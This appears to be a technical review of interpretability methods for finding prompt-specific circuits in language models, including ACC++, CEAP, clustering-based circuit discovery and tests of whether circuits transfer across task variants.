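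Suppose a head is working at one token, the destination, and attends strongly to another, the source. Before the softmax, the source's score is

$$A'_{ds} = x_d^\top \,\Omega\, x_s, \qquad \Omega = W_Q W_K^\top$$

where $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the residual stream at the destination and the source, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the weights that produce the head's queries and keys. ACC++ breaks up $\Omega$ by singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way of writing a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

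$$\Omega = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top, \qquad \text{so} \qquad A'_{ds} = \sum_k (x_d^\top u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k^\top x_s)$$

Each part pairs a direction $u_k$ at the destination with a direction $v_k$ at the source, and $\sigma_k$ is the weight of the pair. The score rises when both tokens have large components of the same sign along their directions. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 of these pairs, and each works like a channel through which earlier components can influence the head's attention. (Some models also add constants to the queries and keys, or rotate them according to position. Franco and colleagues move these operations into the token vectors, so that one decomposition per head is enough.)

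ACC++ then splits the residual stream at the destination into the outputs of all earlier components and measures how much each output contributes along each direction. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal. A head in the tenth layer of GPT-2 small has about 7,500 candidates.

To rank the candidates, ACC++ uses integrated gradients, the same idea as in EAP-IG, but applies it to the attention weight instead of the model's output. The attribution of candidate $i$ is

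$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \int_0^1 p_s(t)\Big(c_{is} - \sum_j c_{ij}\,p_j(t)\Big)\,dt$$

where $c_{ij}$ is what the candidate adds to the score of source token $j$, and $p_j(t)$ is the attention weight on that token when all scores are multiplied by $t$. At $t = 0$ the head attends equally to every token, and at $t = 1$ it attends as it really does. The bracket compares what the candidate adds to the chosen token with what it adds to all the tokens on average, because a candidate that raises every score equally doesn't change the attention at all.

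Finally, ACC++ removes the candidates one by one, starting with the highest attribution, and recomputes the attention weight each time. It stops when the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates become the edges into the head.

Take a head with ten source tokens and three candidates.

| Candidate | Adds to the chosen token | Adds to each other token | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
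| P | 3 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Q | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| R | 1 | 0 | 0.19 |

The chosen token has an attention weight of 0.86, and removing P lowers it to 0.23. If the threshold is 0.25, ACC++ stops there and reports only P. Q contributes most to the raw score but doesn't affect the attention. R does affect the attention, but the trace omits it too. A trace therefore contains enough signals to account for the attention, but not necessarily every signal that contributed.

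If R also added 3, removing P would leave a weight of 0.69, and ACC++ would remove R as well. ACC++ therefore reports both signals when two are redundant, whereas patching them one at a time might suggest that neither matters much. It can't detect backup components that become active only when others fail, because it never reruns the network with the signals removed.

ACC++ repeats the procedure for the source tokens, but removes a candidate from all of them at once because attention is divided among them. To build a circuit, it starts with the components that directly affect the logit of the right answer and traces their attention. It then traces the heads this identifies, and continues until there is nothing left to trace. It stops at MLP blocks because it doesn't explain what led them to write a signal.

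### What a trace establishes

The method needs one forward pass and no corrupted prompt. It implicitly compares each head with one that attends equally to everything, so a trace can include components that would do the same on a corrupted prompt. Patching would miss these components.

The user has to choose a threshold. In an earlier version of the paper, Franco and colleagues set it at 2.5 times the weight each token would get if the head spread its attention equally over all the tokens it can attend to. They chose this value because the distribution of attention weights bends at about that point in all three models they studied. They leave a more principled rule to future work.

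ACC++ circuits are much smaller than those from ACC, which chose components and directions separately and replaced the softmax with a linear approximation. On IOI, the average circuit shrank from 639 edges to 154 for GPT-2 small, and from 7,086 to 215 for Gemma-2 2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. Franco and colleagues argue that the omitted components were spurious, because the attention falls below the threshold even when they are left in place. But a component can fail this test and still contribute, as candidate R does.

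Accounting for attention also differs from faithfulness, because a trace can explain why every head attended where it did without including everything the model needs to produce the answer. As a partial check, Franco and colleagues removed some of the signals during the IOI task. This measurably changed performance, although it hardly changed the residual stream. Removing random signals had much weaker effects.

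They also had a language model label the signals. For each signal, the program collected passages in which it was strong, and the model wrote a short description. A judge, also a language model, then used the description to try to tell these passages from random ones. The labels did better than chance for 63 per cent of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M (an open model of similar size) and 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B. An earlier version of the paper had called the circuits "highly interpretable" in its title. The version for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, is titled *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, and its abstract describes a substantial portion of the signals as interpretable. That wording fits the figures better, at least for the two smaller models.

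Attribution graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues introduced in 2025, also describe one prompt at a time. Researchers train a replacement for parts of the model, made of features that should be easier to interpret, then trace how those features affect one another on a given prompt. Even a detailed graph doesn't show whether the same route serves other prompts, so researchers have to make more graphs and compare them. They also have to check that the replacement works like the original model. ACC++ doesn't need a replacement, but its results also have to be compared across prompts to find out whether a circuit is general.

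### Fifteen wordings and two name orders

To see how circuits vary within a task, Franco and colleagues wrote IOI prompts in 15 wordings, such as "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden" and "While Jack and Kelly were working at the garden". Each wording had two versions, one mentioning the giver first and the other the receiver. They made 100 prompts for each version, 3,000 in all, and traced a circuit for every prompt that the model answered correctly.

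The distance between two circuits was 1 minus their Jaccard overlap. Two circuits counted as sharing an edge only if the signal along it also used the same direction, which is stricter than the usual comparison. Hierarchical clustering then grouped the circuits, starting with each circuit in its own group and repeatedly merging the two groups whose members were closest on average.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two groups by name order, with no clear subgroups for wording. In Pythia-160M, they formed a larger number of small groups by wording. In Gemma-2 2B, neither name order nor wording separated them well.

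Miller and colleagues found that the published IOI circuit scores consistently higher on prompts that mention the giver first. The split in GPT-2 small might explain this result, which was left open above. Wang and colleagues obtained the circuit by averaging over both name orders, so it may fit one of the two groups better.

A clean split doesn't mean that the circuits within a group are nearly the same. The earlier version of the paper reports the average distance between circuits that share a property, divided by the average distance between all the model's circuits. A ratio of 1 means that circuits sharing the property are no closer to each other than the model's circuits are on average.

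| Model | Same name order | Same wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.96 to 0.98 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.78 to 0.92 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.98 to 1.00 | 0.94 to 0.99 |

In GPT-2 small, circuits for prompts with the same name order are only about 3 per cent closer to each other than average. Circuits for prompts with the same wording are about 6 per cent closer, so wording matters in this model too, even though clustering does not reveal clear subgroups based on it.

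These ratios understate the effect of name order and wording if the circuits have little in common to begin with. If the average overlap were 0.1, the average distance would be 0.9, and a distance 3 per cent shorter would mean an overlap of 0.127, which is 27 per cent more. Even so, most of the variation between circuits comes from something other than name order or wording.

Franco and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2 2B responds to finer details of the prompt. That may be right, since the prompts also differ in their names, places and objects. But errors in the traces would also push the ratios towards 1, and the table isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

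### A representative circuit for each group

Franco and colleagues summarise each group by a representative circuit, the one with the smallest total distance to all the others in the group:

$$\hat{c} = \arg\min_{c} \sum_i d(c_i, c)$$

where the $c_i$ are the circuits in the group and $d$ is the distance between two circuits.

Unlike an average, a representative circuit was traced on a real prompt, so it can't contain a path made of edges that the model only ever uses on different prompts. But it includes whatever was peculiar to that prompt, may lack an edge that most of the group shares, and doesn't show how much the group varies. In Gemma-2 2B, circuits from two prompts with the same wording are hardly more similar than any other two, so a single circuit would be a poor representative of its wording.

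Franco and colleagues compared the representative circuits of the two groups in GPT-2 small. For each head, they added up the incoming signals at the destination token and calculated the cosine similarity between the totals for the two name orders. The similarity is 1 when the totals point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Many heads received similar signals in both circuits. The main exception was a name mover with a negative similarity, although the signals arrived at the same token.

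The automatic labels suggest why. In the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a feature labelled "second item in a parallel pair". Another head writes the same feature at the final "to", which suppresses "Jack". Because the features match, the name mover attends from "to" to "Kelly" and copies the name.

This cue can't work when the receiver comes first, as in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to". For these prompts, the labels are vaguer, such as "structural or sequence-completing token". Franco and colleagues conclude that the same head does its job with two different sets of incoming signals, one based on finding the second item and the other on broader structural cues.

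The difference in signals was measured, but the interpretation of those signals is more tentative. A vague label may reflect a poor description by the language model rather than a general-purpose signal. The comparison also uses only two prompts, which differ in wording and names as well as name order. One could test the interpretation directly by writing the "second item" feature at the other name and checking whether the name mover's attention shifts to that name.

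### The same task in four languages

Franco and colleagues also translated the IOI prompts into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced circuits in mGPT, a multilingual model. Using ACC++, they confirmed an earlier finding that a model can use the same components for an IOI prompt and its translation.

The circuits grouped first by name order, regardless of language. Within each name order, they grouped by language, although Spanish and Portuguese were more mixed than the others. So the components were largely the same in all four languages, but some signals between them were specific to one language.

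The researchers then compared the average distance between two languages' circuits with published measures of how much the languages differ. The correlation was 0.83 for differences in syntax and 0.88 for distance in the family tree of languages. In Gemma-2 2B, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.84.

Four languages give only six pairs, and these aren't independent, because each language appears in three of them. Franco and colleagues call the result suggestive. Related languages also share many words and word fragments, so the circuits for Spanish and Portuguese might be similar partly because their tokens are.

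### Template groups that share almost no edges

Wu and colleagues found a sharper division with a method based on edge scores. They used conductance-based EAP (CEAP), the refinement of EAP-IG mentioned earlier. If the path from the corrupted to the clean prompt has $K$ steps and $g_k$ is the slope at step $k$, the two scores are

$$I_{\text{EAP-IG}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,\frac{a_K - a_0}{K}, \qquad I_{\text{CEAP}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1} - a_k)$$

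where $a_k$ is the activation at step $k$. Suppose that there are two steps. The activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first and stays there in the second, while the slope is 0 in the first and 2 in the second. EAP-IG gives a score of 1. CEAP gives 0, because the metric didn't respond to the activation while the activation was changing.

Wu and colleagues prove that when several branches add up to the output, CEAP always ranks them in the order of their true patching effects, and that EAP-IG does not always do so. They also drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from the same pool and used each method to find a circuit for each set. Across sets, the CEAP circuits overlapped at least as much as the EAP-IG circuits, and often more. This suggests that some of the variation between EAP-IG circuits comes from the method rather than the model.

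They then took 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts from various templates, scored the edges of GPT-2 small on each prompt separately, and built a circuit for each prompt. All the circuits had the same size, chosen so that the average error in faithfulness was below 0.2. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges.

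Errors in the scores can't easily explain this pattern, because they would have lowered the overlap within the groups too. The division also appeared when Wu and colleagues compared the prompts' edge rankings instead of their circuits. They also saw circuits vary by template in Pythia-160M, and in both models on IOI and on the task of continuing a span of years.

Agreement templates can differ in grammar as well as wording. The next verb has to agree with a noun near the start of the sentence after "The senators like to watch television shows and", but with the noun just before it after "The teachers the parent". A linguist might call these different problems, so the model's use of different edges for them is less surprising than it would be for two paraphrases.

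Wu and colleagues argue that because people can express a task in countless templates, nobody can find a circuit that covers all of them, or reliably predict how altering a task's circuit will affect prompts from an untested template. They tested whether sparse training, which is supposed to give models more compact circuits, would make a model use one circuit for every template, and found no strong evidence that it does.

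But an unlimited number of templates could still use a limited number of circuits. In their agreement data, many templates shared edges, and there were only two clearly separate groups. If new templates mostly fell into a few existing groups, a short list of circuits might cover the task reasonably well. To find out, one would have to keep adding templates and see whether new groups stop appearing.

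The result also complicates methods that use paraphrases to reduce noise. According to Franco and colleagues, *Query Circuits* finds a circuit for one query by combining EAP-IG scores over several paraphrases. If some paraphrases belong to another template group, combining their scores reintroduces the averaging problem on a smaller scale.

### Sorting prompts before averaging

Rai and colleagues keep the standard procedure but sort the prompts into groups before they average. They call this Data-driven Circuit Discovery (DCD). It leaves open how to sort the prompts, and they tried a method based on clustering:

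1. Score every edge on every prompt with EAP-IG. Each prompt then has its own list of scores.
2. For each prompt, find the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99 per cent of the total absolute score. Replace the scores of these edges with 1 and all others with 0.
3. Reduce each list to 20 numbers by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the prompts differ most.
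4. Divide the prompts into $K$ clusters with k-means, which looks for $K$ central points such that each prompt is close to one of them.
5. Average the original scores within each cluster and build one circuit per cluster.

This would solve the earlier example with four edges. Edges A, C and D have nonzero scores in context 1, and edges B, C and D do in context 2. Prompts from the two contexts therefore have different lists of ones and zeros, so clustering can separate them. Averaging within each cluster gives one circuit with A, C and D and another with B, C and D, and each is perfectly faithful in its own context.

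The method can still miss a difference in sign. Suppose the network had only edges C and D, where D raises the logit difference in one context and lowers it in the other. Every prompt would get the same list of ones and zeros, so the method couldn't separate the two contexts, and D's average score over an even mix of them would again be zero. Keeping the signs would avoid this but add noise.

The 99 per cent cutoff probably also includes many minor edges. Each counts as much as an important one, so edges that hardly affect the answer could put two prompts in different clusters.

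### Comparison with random groups

Any division of the prompts produces several circuits that differ somewhat by chance, so Rai and colleagues also divided the same prompts at random into the same number of groups.

They began with mixtures of different tasks, each with 1,000 prompts. They used 60 per cent of the prompts to find the circuits, 20 per cent to choose settings and 20 per cent for testing. In all three mixtures, every cluster contained prompts from only one task. The mixture for GPT-2 small had three variants each of IOI and sequence completion. The method found four clusters for IOI and three for sequence completion.

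The clusters matched the variants less well. One IOI cluster consisted mainly of prompts with three people and another of prompts with two. Two more contained prompts that use labels such as "Person X" instead of names. The sequence completion clusters mixed all three variants.

Separating the tasks is an easy test, since IOI and sequence completion prompts can be sorted by their text alone. The faithfulness scores are more informative. The sequence completion circuits had high faithfulness on their own task and nearly none on almost all IOI prompts, and the IOI circuits showed the reverse. Circuits from random groups worked on both tasks, as expected from the earlier experiments with mixed data.

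Clusters within IOI were less distinct in this respect. One of the two circuits for "Person X" prompts worked best on those prompts, but the other didn't.

Rai and colleagues then applied the method to 136 pairs of variants of the same task. They looked most closely at seven pairs, four from IOI and three from entity binding, for which they had already found that neither variant's circuit is adequate for the other.

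Clustering separated the two variants in all seven pairs. For IOI, every prompt was in a cluster dominated by one variant, and for entity binding, between 87 and 99 per cent were. With random groups, the figure would be about 50 per cent. The seven pairs involve 13 variants, because one appears twice, and 11 of the 13 had a cluster of their own. The method spread the other two over several clusters. Both were entity binding variants in Qwen2.5 7B that ask about an item in the middle of the list.

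The circuits themselves differed less consistently. In four of the seven pairs, different cluster circuits clearly worked on different variants, and a fifth pair showed a weaker, one-sided version of this split. But circuits from random groups also split visibly in two of the seven pairs. With so few pairs, the difference between four and two could easily be chance.

For the other 129 pairs, where at least one variant's circuit works on the other, the clusters were not consistently more structured than random groups. This is partly because there was often less difference to find, since any sensible division should give circuits that work on both variants when one mechanism serves both. But in 86 of these pairs, only one variant's circuit works on the other, so the circuits do differ in some way that the method doesn't reliably detect.

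It did detect a one-way case in addition in Llama 3.1 8B. The circuit from the cluster of three-number sums also worked on two-number sums, but the circuit from the two-number cluster worked only on two-number sums.

Rai and colleagues treat the clusters as hypotheses about where mechanisms differ, to be tested by running the circuits. That seems right, because clustering sorted the prompts much better than it separated the circuits by what they could do. Whether the model also computes the answer differently in two clusters is a separate question.

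### Choosing the number of clusters and placing new prompts

K-means divides the prompts into a preset number of clusters, even if the model handles them all in the same way. For the mixtures of tasks, Rai and colleagues chose this number with the gap statistic, which compares how tightly the prompts cluster with how tightly random data without any groups would. For variants of one task, the gap statistic gave too many clusters, so they used the known number of variants instead.

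The method was therefore given the number of variants, but not which prompt belonged to which variant. Someone studying a new task wouldn't know this number. They could try several numbers and keep the divisions that recur on new samples of prompts, or keep only those whose circuits work on different prompts. Hierarchical clustering only postpones the choice, because they would still have to decide where to cut the tree.

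A second problem is telling which circuit applies to a new prompt. To check that the cluster circuits together covered the test prompts, Rai and colleagues scored each prompt by the faithfulness of the circuit that did best on it. This shows that a suitable circuit exists, but finding it requires trying them all, and the best score tends to rise with more circuits anyway. They leave open how to assign new prompts to circuits.

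One could score the edges on the new prompt and assign it to the nearest cluster, but this requires a corrupted version of the prompt and a known right answer. By then, one has measured most of what the circuit was supposed to predict. A rule about the prompt itself, such as "the giver comes first", would be more useful and would play the same role as a label in an LDAG. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that some clusters may not have a description that people can understand.

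Finally, the clusters can only be as good as the attribution scores, and different variants may need different corruptions. Rai and colleagues replaced one name in IOI prompts with two people, but two names in prompts with three. The scores for these variants could therefore differ even if the model processed the clean prompts the same way, and the clusters would reflect that difference.

ACC++ avoids this problem because it needs no corrupted prompts, although its results depend on the attention threshold. Clustering the same prompts with both methods would be a useful check, since groups found by both would be less likely to result from the corruption or the threshold. The methods would still give different groups where the difference lies in MLP blocks, because ACC++ doesn't trace through them.

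## Whether a circuit found on some prompts holds on others

Rai and colleagues tested directly whether the circuits found on two prompt sets each work on the other set's prompts, which can't be determined from the circuits' overlap. They used 136 pairs of prompt sets, with both sets in each pair taken from the same task.

### The transfer test

They wrote 32 variants of their four tasks. Variants of a task differ in complexity (two people or three), syntax (active or passive voice) or domain (names, or labels such as "Person X"). For each variant, they found a circuit with EAP-IG and measured its faithfulness, using the same settings as in their experiment with mixed tasks. They mostly compared variants that differ in only one respect, so they could attribute a failure to that difference.

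Let $f(C_i, j)$ be the faithfulness, on variant $j$, of the circuit found on variant $i$. The shortfall is

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, j) - f(C_i, j)$$

In words: how much worse the borrowed circuit does than the variant's own.

Some shortfall will appear by chance, because each score comes from only 200 prompts. To estimate how much, Rai and colleagues drew two random samples from a variant's test prompts, with replacement, and scored the variant's own circuit on both. They repeated this 2,000 times and called the 95th percentile of the differences the noise floor. A transfer fails only if the shortfall exceeds the larger of the two variants' floors. The median floor was 0.056, with a low of 0.013 for addition and a high of 0.219 for entity binding.

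The floor accounts for variation in the test prompts but not in the prompts used to find the circuit. Circuits found on two halves of the same variant's prompts overlapped by only 0.58, so a new sample would give a somewhat different circuit and possibly a different score. A shortfall just above the floor is therefore weak evidence.

If both circuits transfer, the test provides no evidence that the variants rely on different mechanisms. If neither transfers, the evidence of a difference is strongest. If only one transfers, Rai and colleagues suggest that one variant's mechanism may include everything the other needs, or that the two mechanisms may partly overlap. A third possibility is that one of the circuits is poor.

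### Results for 136 pairs

| Task | Model | Both transfer | One transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| IOI | Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| IOI | Qwen2.5 7B | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Entity binding | Llama 3.1 8B | 19 | 31 | 1 |
| Entity binding | Qwen2.5 7B | 9 | 39 | 2 |
| Addition | Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | All three models | 9 | 0 | 0 |
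| Total | | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Both circuits transfer in just under a third of the pairs. If each direction counts separately, 172 of the 272 transfers succeed. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, because it has many variants and each list length or position pairs with every other. For the other 35 pairs, the counts are 15, 16 and 4. The proportions therefore depend a good deal on which variants the researchers chose to write.

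Some circuits do seem to transfer in only one direction. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on IOI prompts that mention the receiver first scores 0.52 on prompts that mention the giver first, while the circuit found on giver-first prompts scores 0.85. On receiver-first prompts, the giver-first circuit scores 0.55 and the receiver-first circuit 0.59, a difference within the noise. Patching every edge directly gives the same asymmetry. These two name orders also separated cleanly in the traces of Franco and colleagues, so the two groups of circuits differ in performance as well as in their edges. But the giver-first circuit seems to contain most of what the model needs for either order.

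Other one-way results probably come from a poor circuit. In Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit for entity binding with three items scores only 0.41 on its own prompts. It fails on all six other list lengths, while the circuits from those lengths score at least 0.82 on three-item lists. The simplest explanation for these six one-way pairs is that EAP-IG selected the wrong edges for three-item lists.

The failures are also small. No circuit scores below 0.90 on another variant, and the largest shortfall is about 0.03. Yet the circuits for two-number and three-number sums overlap by only 0.36. In general, overlap predicted transfer poorly. Its median was 0.54 for pairs where both circuits transfer, 0.55 where only one does, and 0.45 where neither does.

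### The seven pairs where neither circuit transfers

In the clearest of these pairs, one set of IOI prompts uses names and the other uses labels. Neither circuit transfers to the other set in any of the three models. In GPT-2 small, the name circuit scores 0.56 on the label prompts, where the label circuit scores 0.83. The label circuit scores 0.60 on the name prompts, where the name circuit scores 0.73. The two circuits overlap by 0.30.

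Using labels instead of ordinary names changes the problem slightly, though people would call it the same task. The label prompts end with "gave a drink to Person", and the model has already seen the word "Person" followed by a letter three times. It could use that repetition to find candidate answers, which it can't do with ordinary names.

Three of the other four pairs are less convincing, because one of the failing circuits still scores above 0.9:

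| Model and task | Circuit from | Tested on | Its score | Own circuit's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, entity binding | questions about the 8th item | questions about the 3rd | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, entity binding | questions about the 8th item | questions about the 4th | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IOI | prompts with three people | prompts with an extra sentence | 0.91 | 0.98 |

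A perfect score is 1, so in the top row the borrowed circuit matches the full model's behaviour more closely than the variant's own circuit does. It counts as a failure only because its score is lower.

The criterion has the opposite problem when a borrowed circuit overshoots, because the transfer still counts as successful. In Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit found on eight-item lists scores 1.98 on two-item lists, nearly double the effect it is supposed to reproduce, while the circuit found on two-item lists scores 1.11. Comparing each score's distance from 1 would avoid both problems.

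### Why the position of an item matters

The entity binding prompts used to test position list eight items, such as "The fan is in box E, the computer is in box H", and then ask what one of the boxes contains. The variants differ only in whether the question is about the first item, the second, and so on. These are some of the scores for Qwen2.5 7B:

| Circuit from questions about | 1st item | 4th item | 7th item | 8th item |
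|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st item | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| 4th item | 1.35 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 7th item | 1.28 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 8th item | 1.22 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The circuit for the first item scores 0.27 on questions about the eighth, while the eighth item's own circuit scores 0.93 on them. (The paper's text gives 0.93 as the first circuit's score on its own prompts, but the full results give 0.80.) The circuit for the eighth item, however, works on questions about the first. In Llama 3.1 8B, neither of the corresponding circuits works on the other's questions.

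Rai and colleagues cite a possible explanation from Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), whose *Mixing Mechanisms* describes three ways in which language models retrieve an item from a list like this:

- With the positional mechanism, the model works out that box H belongs to the second pair, then retrieves the object in the second pair.
- With the lexical mechanism, it uses the letter H itself to find the object bound to it, wherever the pair stands in the list.
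- With the reflexive mechanism, it follows a pointer that leads directly to the object "computer".

Retrieving by the box's position in the list, by its letter, or by a pointer to the object normally gives the same answer, but copying the retrieval signal from one prompt into another can show which one the model uses. Suppose the first prompt asks about box H, which holds the tie and is fifth in the list. In the second prompt, box H is second and holds the computer, the fifth box holds the plant, and the tie is in another box. After the copy, the model should answer "plant" if the signal is a position, "computer" if it is the letter H, and "tie" if it is a pointer to the object.

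Earlier researchers used short lists and found strong evidence for the positional mechanism. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that this mechanism becomes unreliable in the middle of longer lists, and that models compensate with the other two. The pattern held across nine models and ten tasks. A simple causal model combining the three mechanisms agreed with the language models' next-token predictions about 95 per cent of the time.

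So the position of the item changes how much each mechanism contributes, and we would expect the circuit to change too. But this doesn't explain the pattern in the transfer results. If models rely on position mainly at the two ends of a list, the circuits for the first and last items should resemble each other and differ from those for the middle items. In Qwen2.5 7B, the overlap instead falls steadily with distance, from between 0.60 and 0.76 for neighbouring positions to 0.41 for the first and eighth. Perhaps the positional mechanism uses different edges to find the start and the end of a list. Rai and colleagues didn't test which mechanisms each circuit contains, but running the copying experiment inside the circuits could show this.

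### The IOI circuit on prompts that should defeat it

A circuit can also transfer for the wrong reason. Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as an algorithm that finds all the names, removes any that occur twice, and outputs the one that remains. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit on prompts for which this algorithm has no answer. One example begins "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary was happy" and ends with "John gave a drink to". Both names occur twice, so the algorithm removes both. In a second set of prompts, the receiver's name occurs three times.

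The study ran GPT-2 small and its published indirect object identification (IOI) circuit on 200 prompts of each kind. Faithfulness here is the circuit's average logit difference divided by the model's.

| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Receiver named twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Receiver named three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

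The full model still gives the correct name a higher logit than the other name, though by a smaller margin. The circuit's performance hardly drops, and on the third set of prompts its logit difference is more than twice the model's.

This result comes from how researchers test a circuit. In the original prompts, only the giver's name is repeated, so only the second "John" has an important effect on the duplicate token heads. Wang and colleagues therefore left the paths from the other words to these heads out of the circuit. To test the circuit, researchers replace the activations on those paths with averages, so the second "Mary" in the new prompts can't affect the duplicate token heads. These heads respond only to "John", the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers' attention away from him, and the name movers copy "Mary".

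Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 hacking", S2 being the second mention of the subject, John. They confirmed it by comparing the circuit's attention with the full model's. One S-inhibition head in layer 8 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the circuit. The full model doesn't solve the prompts this way, so the circuit's success is a by-product of the ablation.

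In the terms used for labeled graphs, the missing edges were idle on the original prompts, which had no second "Mary" to detect, and are active on the new ones.

Nainani and colleagues then looked for the circuits that the model uses on the new prompts. For each set, the best-fitting circuit kept all 26 heads and all 110 edges of the original. One circuit added ten edges from the second "Mary", and the other added those plus ten from the third. The circuits' faithfulness was 0.77 and 0.78. The added edges lower the logit difference because they lead the S-inhibition heads to suppress the right answer as well as the wrong one.

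They found these edges by adding paths to the old circuit, which biases the search towards finding reuse. But they also repeated Wang and colleagues' patching on the new prompts, and the same heads had the largest effects. This is good evidence that the model reuses its components for these prompts. About a fifth of the behaviour remains unexplained, and the study covers one model and one task.

It's also unclear how the model chooses between two repeated names. Their order matters here too. When the receiver was named twice, the model's logit difference was 2.83 if the receiver came first and 1.20 if the giver did. One head in layer 2 attends much more to whichever name comes first, and Nainani and colleagues suggest that it helps determine which name the model suppresses.

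So the heads and edges transferred without the algorithm. The original circuit would pass Rai and colleagues' criterion on both sets of prompts, because it scores higher than the new circuits. The problem is noticeable only if a score far above 1 is treated as a failure.

### Stable circuits and accuracy

If a model uses different circuits for different versions of a task, it might also be more likely to fail on some of them. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, tries to turn this idea into a measurement. Sun doesn't select a set of edges. Instead, a "soft circuit" gives every edge a number,

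$$c(e) = \mathbb{E}\left[L(M_{\{e\}}(x), y) - L(M(x), y)\right]$$

where $L$ measures the model's performance on prompt $x$ with answer $y$, and $M_{\{e\}}$ is the model with edge $e$ ablated. This avoids having to choose a cutoff, but it is still an average over prompts.

One then divides the task into subtasks, for example by the number of digits in a sum, and computes a soft circuit for each. Two soft circuits are $\alpha$-equivalent if their similarity $K$ is at least $\alpha$. Sun uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two circuits rank all the edges in the same order. A model is $\varepsilon$-circuit stable if

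$$\inf_{S} \; \mathbb{E}_{s,s' \sim S}\left[K(c_s, c_{s'})\right] > \varepsilon$$

Here $S$ is one way of dividing the task, and $s$ and $s'$ are two subtasks drawn at random, with common ones drawn more often. The infimum means the average similarity must exceed $\varepsilon$ for every division on a chosen list.

The average gives more weight to common subtasks, so it can hide a rare one, as a task-level circuit can. Suppose one subtask makes up 5 per cent of the prompts and has a similarity of 0 with all the others, which have a similarity of 1 with one another. The average similarity is still $0.95^2 + 0.05^2$, or about 0.91.

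Sun tested Gemma-2 2B on sums of two numbers, each with one to eight digits, which gives 64 subtasks. At $\alpha = 0.6$, they formed roughly five families:

- sums in which both numbers have the same number of digits
- sums in which the lengths differ by one digit
- sums with a longer first number
- sums with a longer second number
- sums with a single-digit second number

The families depend heavily on the threshold $\alpha$. At 0.4 there was only one family, and as $\alpha$ approached 1, every subtask became its own family. A method of plotting the circuits that doesn't use a threshold also showed the five groups.

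Accuracy followed a similar pattern. The model did better when the longer number came first, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points over the same two lengths in the opposite order. Accuracy fell smoothly within a family as the numbers got longer, but could drop sharply between families. Sun concludes that the model hasn't fully learned that the order of the numbers doesn't matter.

The differences in accuracy support that conclusion on their own. The circuits add a possible cause, but the evidence for it is a correlation, since Sun didn't run one subtask's circuit on another's prompts in this comparison. A model could also use different edges for the two orders and get both right. Most of the more than 79,000 edges are presumably unimportant, so a rank correlation may depend largely on how those edges are ordered. Sun reports that stability also predicts generalisation on Boolean expressions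 and sports questions, and that asking a model to reason step by step can make its circuits more stable.

### Whether one can steer a model through its circuit

Transfer matters to people who want to change a model's behaviour. They might find a task's circuit, adjust it, and expect the model to behave differently on that task. Wu and colleagues doubt that this works reliably on untested templates. They acknowledge that interventions on circuits have improved benchmark scores, but a benchmark covers only a limited range of wordings.

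They use the pair of agreement prompts described earlier as an example of an intervention that goes wrong. The circuit from the senators prompt favoured the wrong verb form on the teachers prompt, which they say pushed the model in the opposite direction from the one intended.

That may overstate what happened. In this test, everything outside the circuit keeps its value from the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", which calls for the other verb form. A circuit that carried no relevant information would leave the model's answer to that prompt unchanged, and that answer would probably favour the wrong form too. Wu and colleagues' comparison doesn't include the corrupted prompt's score, so we can't tell whether the transferred circuit did harm or had no effect. The circuit from the teachers prompt did much better on the senators prompt, with a preference of 0.26 for the right form,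 compared with 0.35 for the full model, so transfer again seems to work in only one direction.

The experiment also differs from the usual kind of steering. It restores the model's own activations inside a circuit and blocks the rest of the network, whereas steering changes part of the network and leaves the whole network running. An intervention that fails in one setting may work in the other. The general worry is therefore reasonable, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. A better test would make one fixed change to a circuit found on some templates and measure the effect on many other templates.

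Wu and colleagues suggest comparing the circuits for the available templates and trusting an intervention more if the circuits are similar. The results for addition suggest that this would be too cautious in some cases, since those circuits transferred almost perfectly despite an overlap of about 0.36. Running each circuit on the other templates' prompts would be more informative and takes little extra work once the circuits have been found.

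### Weight-sparse models

One could also try to train models that use the same circuit for every template. Gao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with most of their weights fixed at zero and found that these models have smaller task circuits. Wu and colleagues asked whether the circuits are smaller because the model merges computations it would otherwise do separately for each template.

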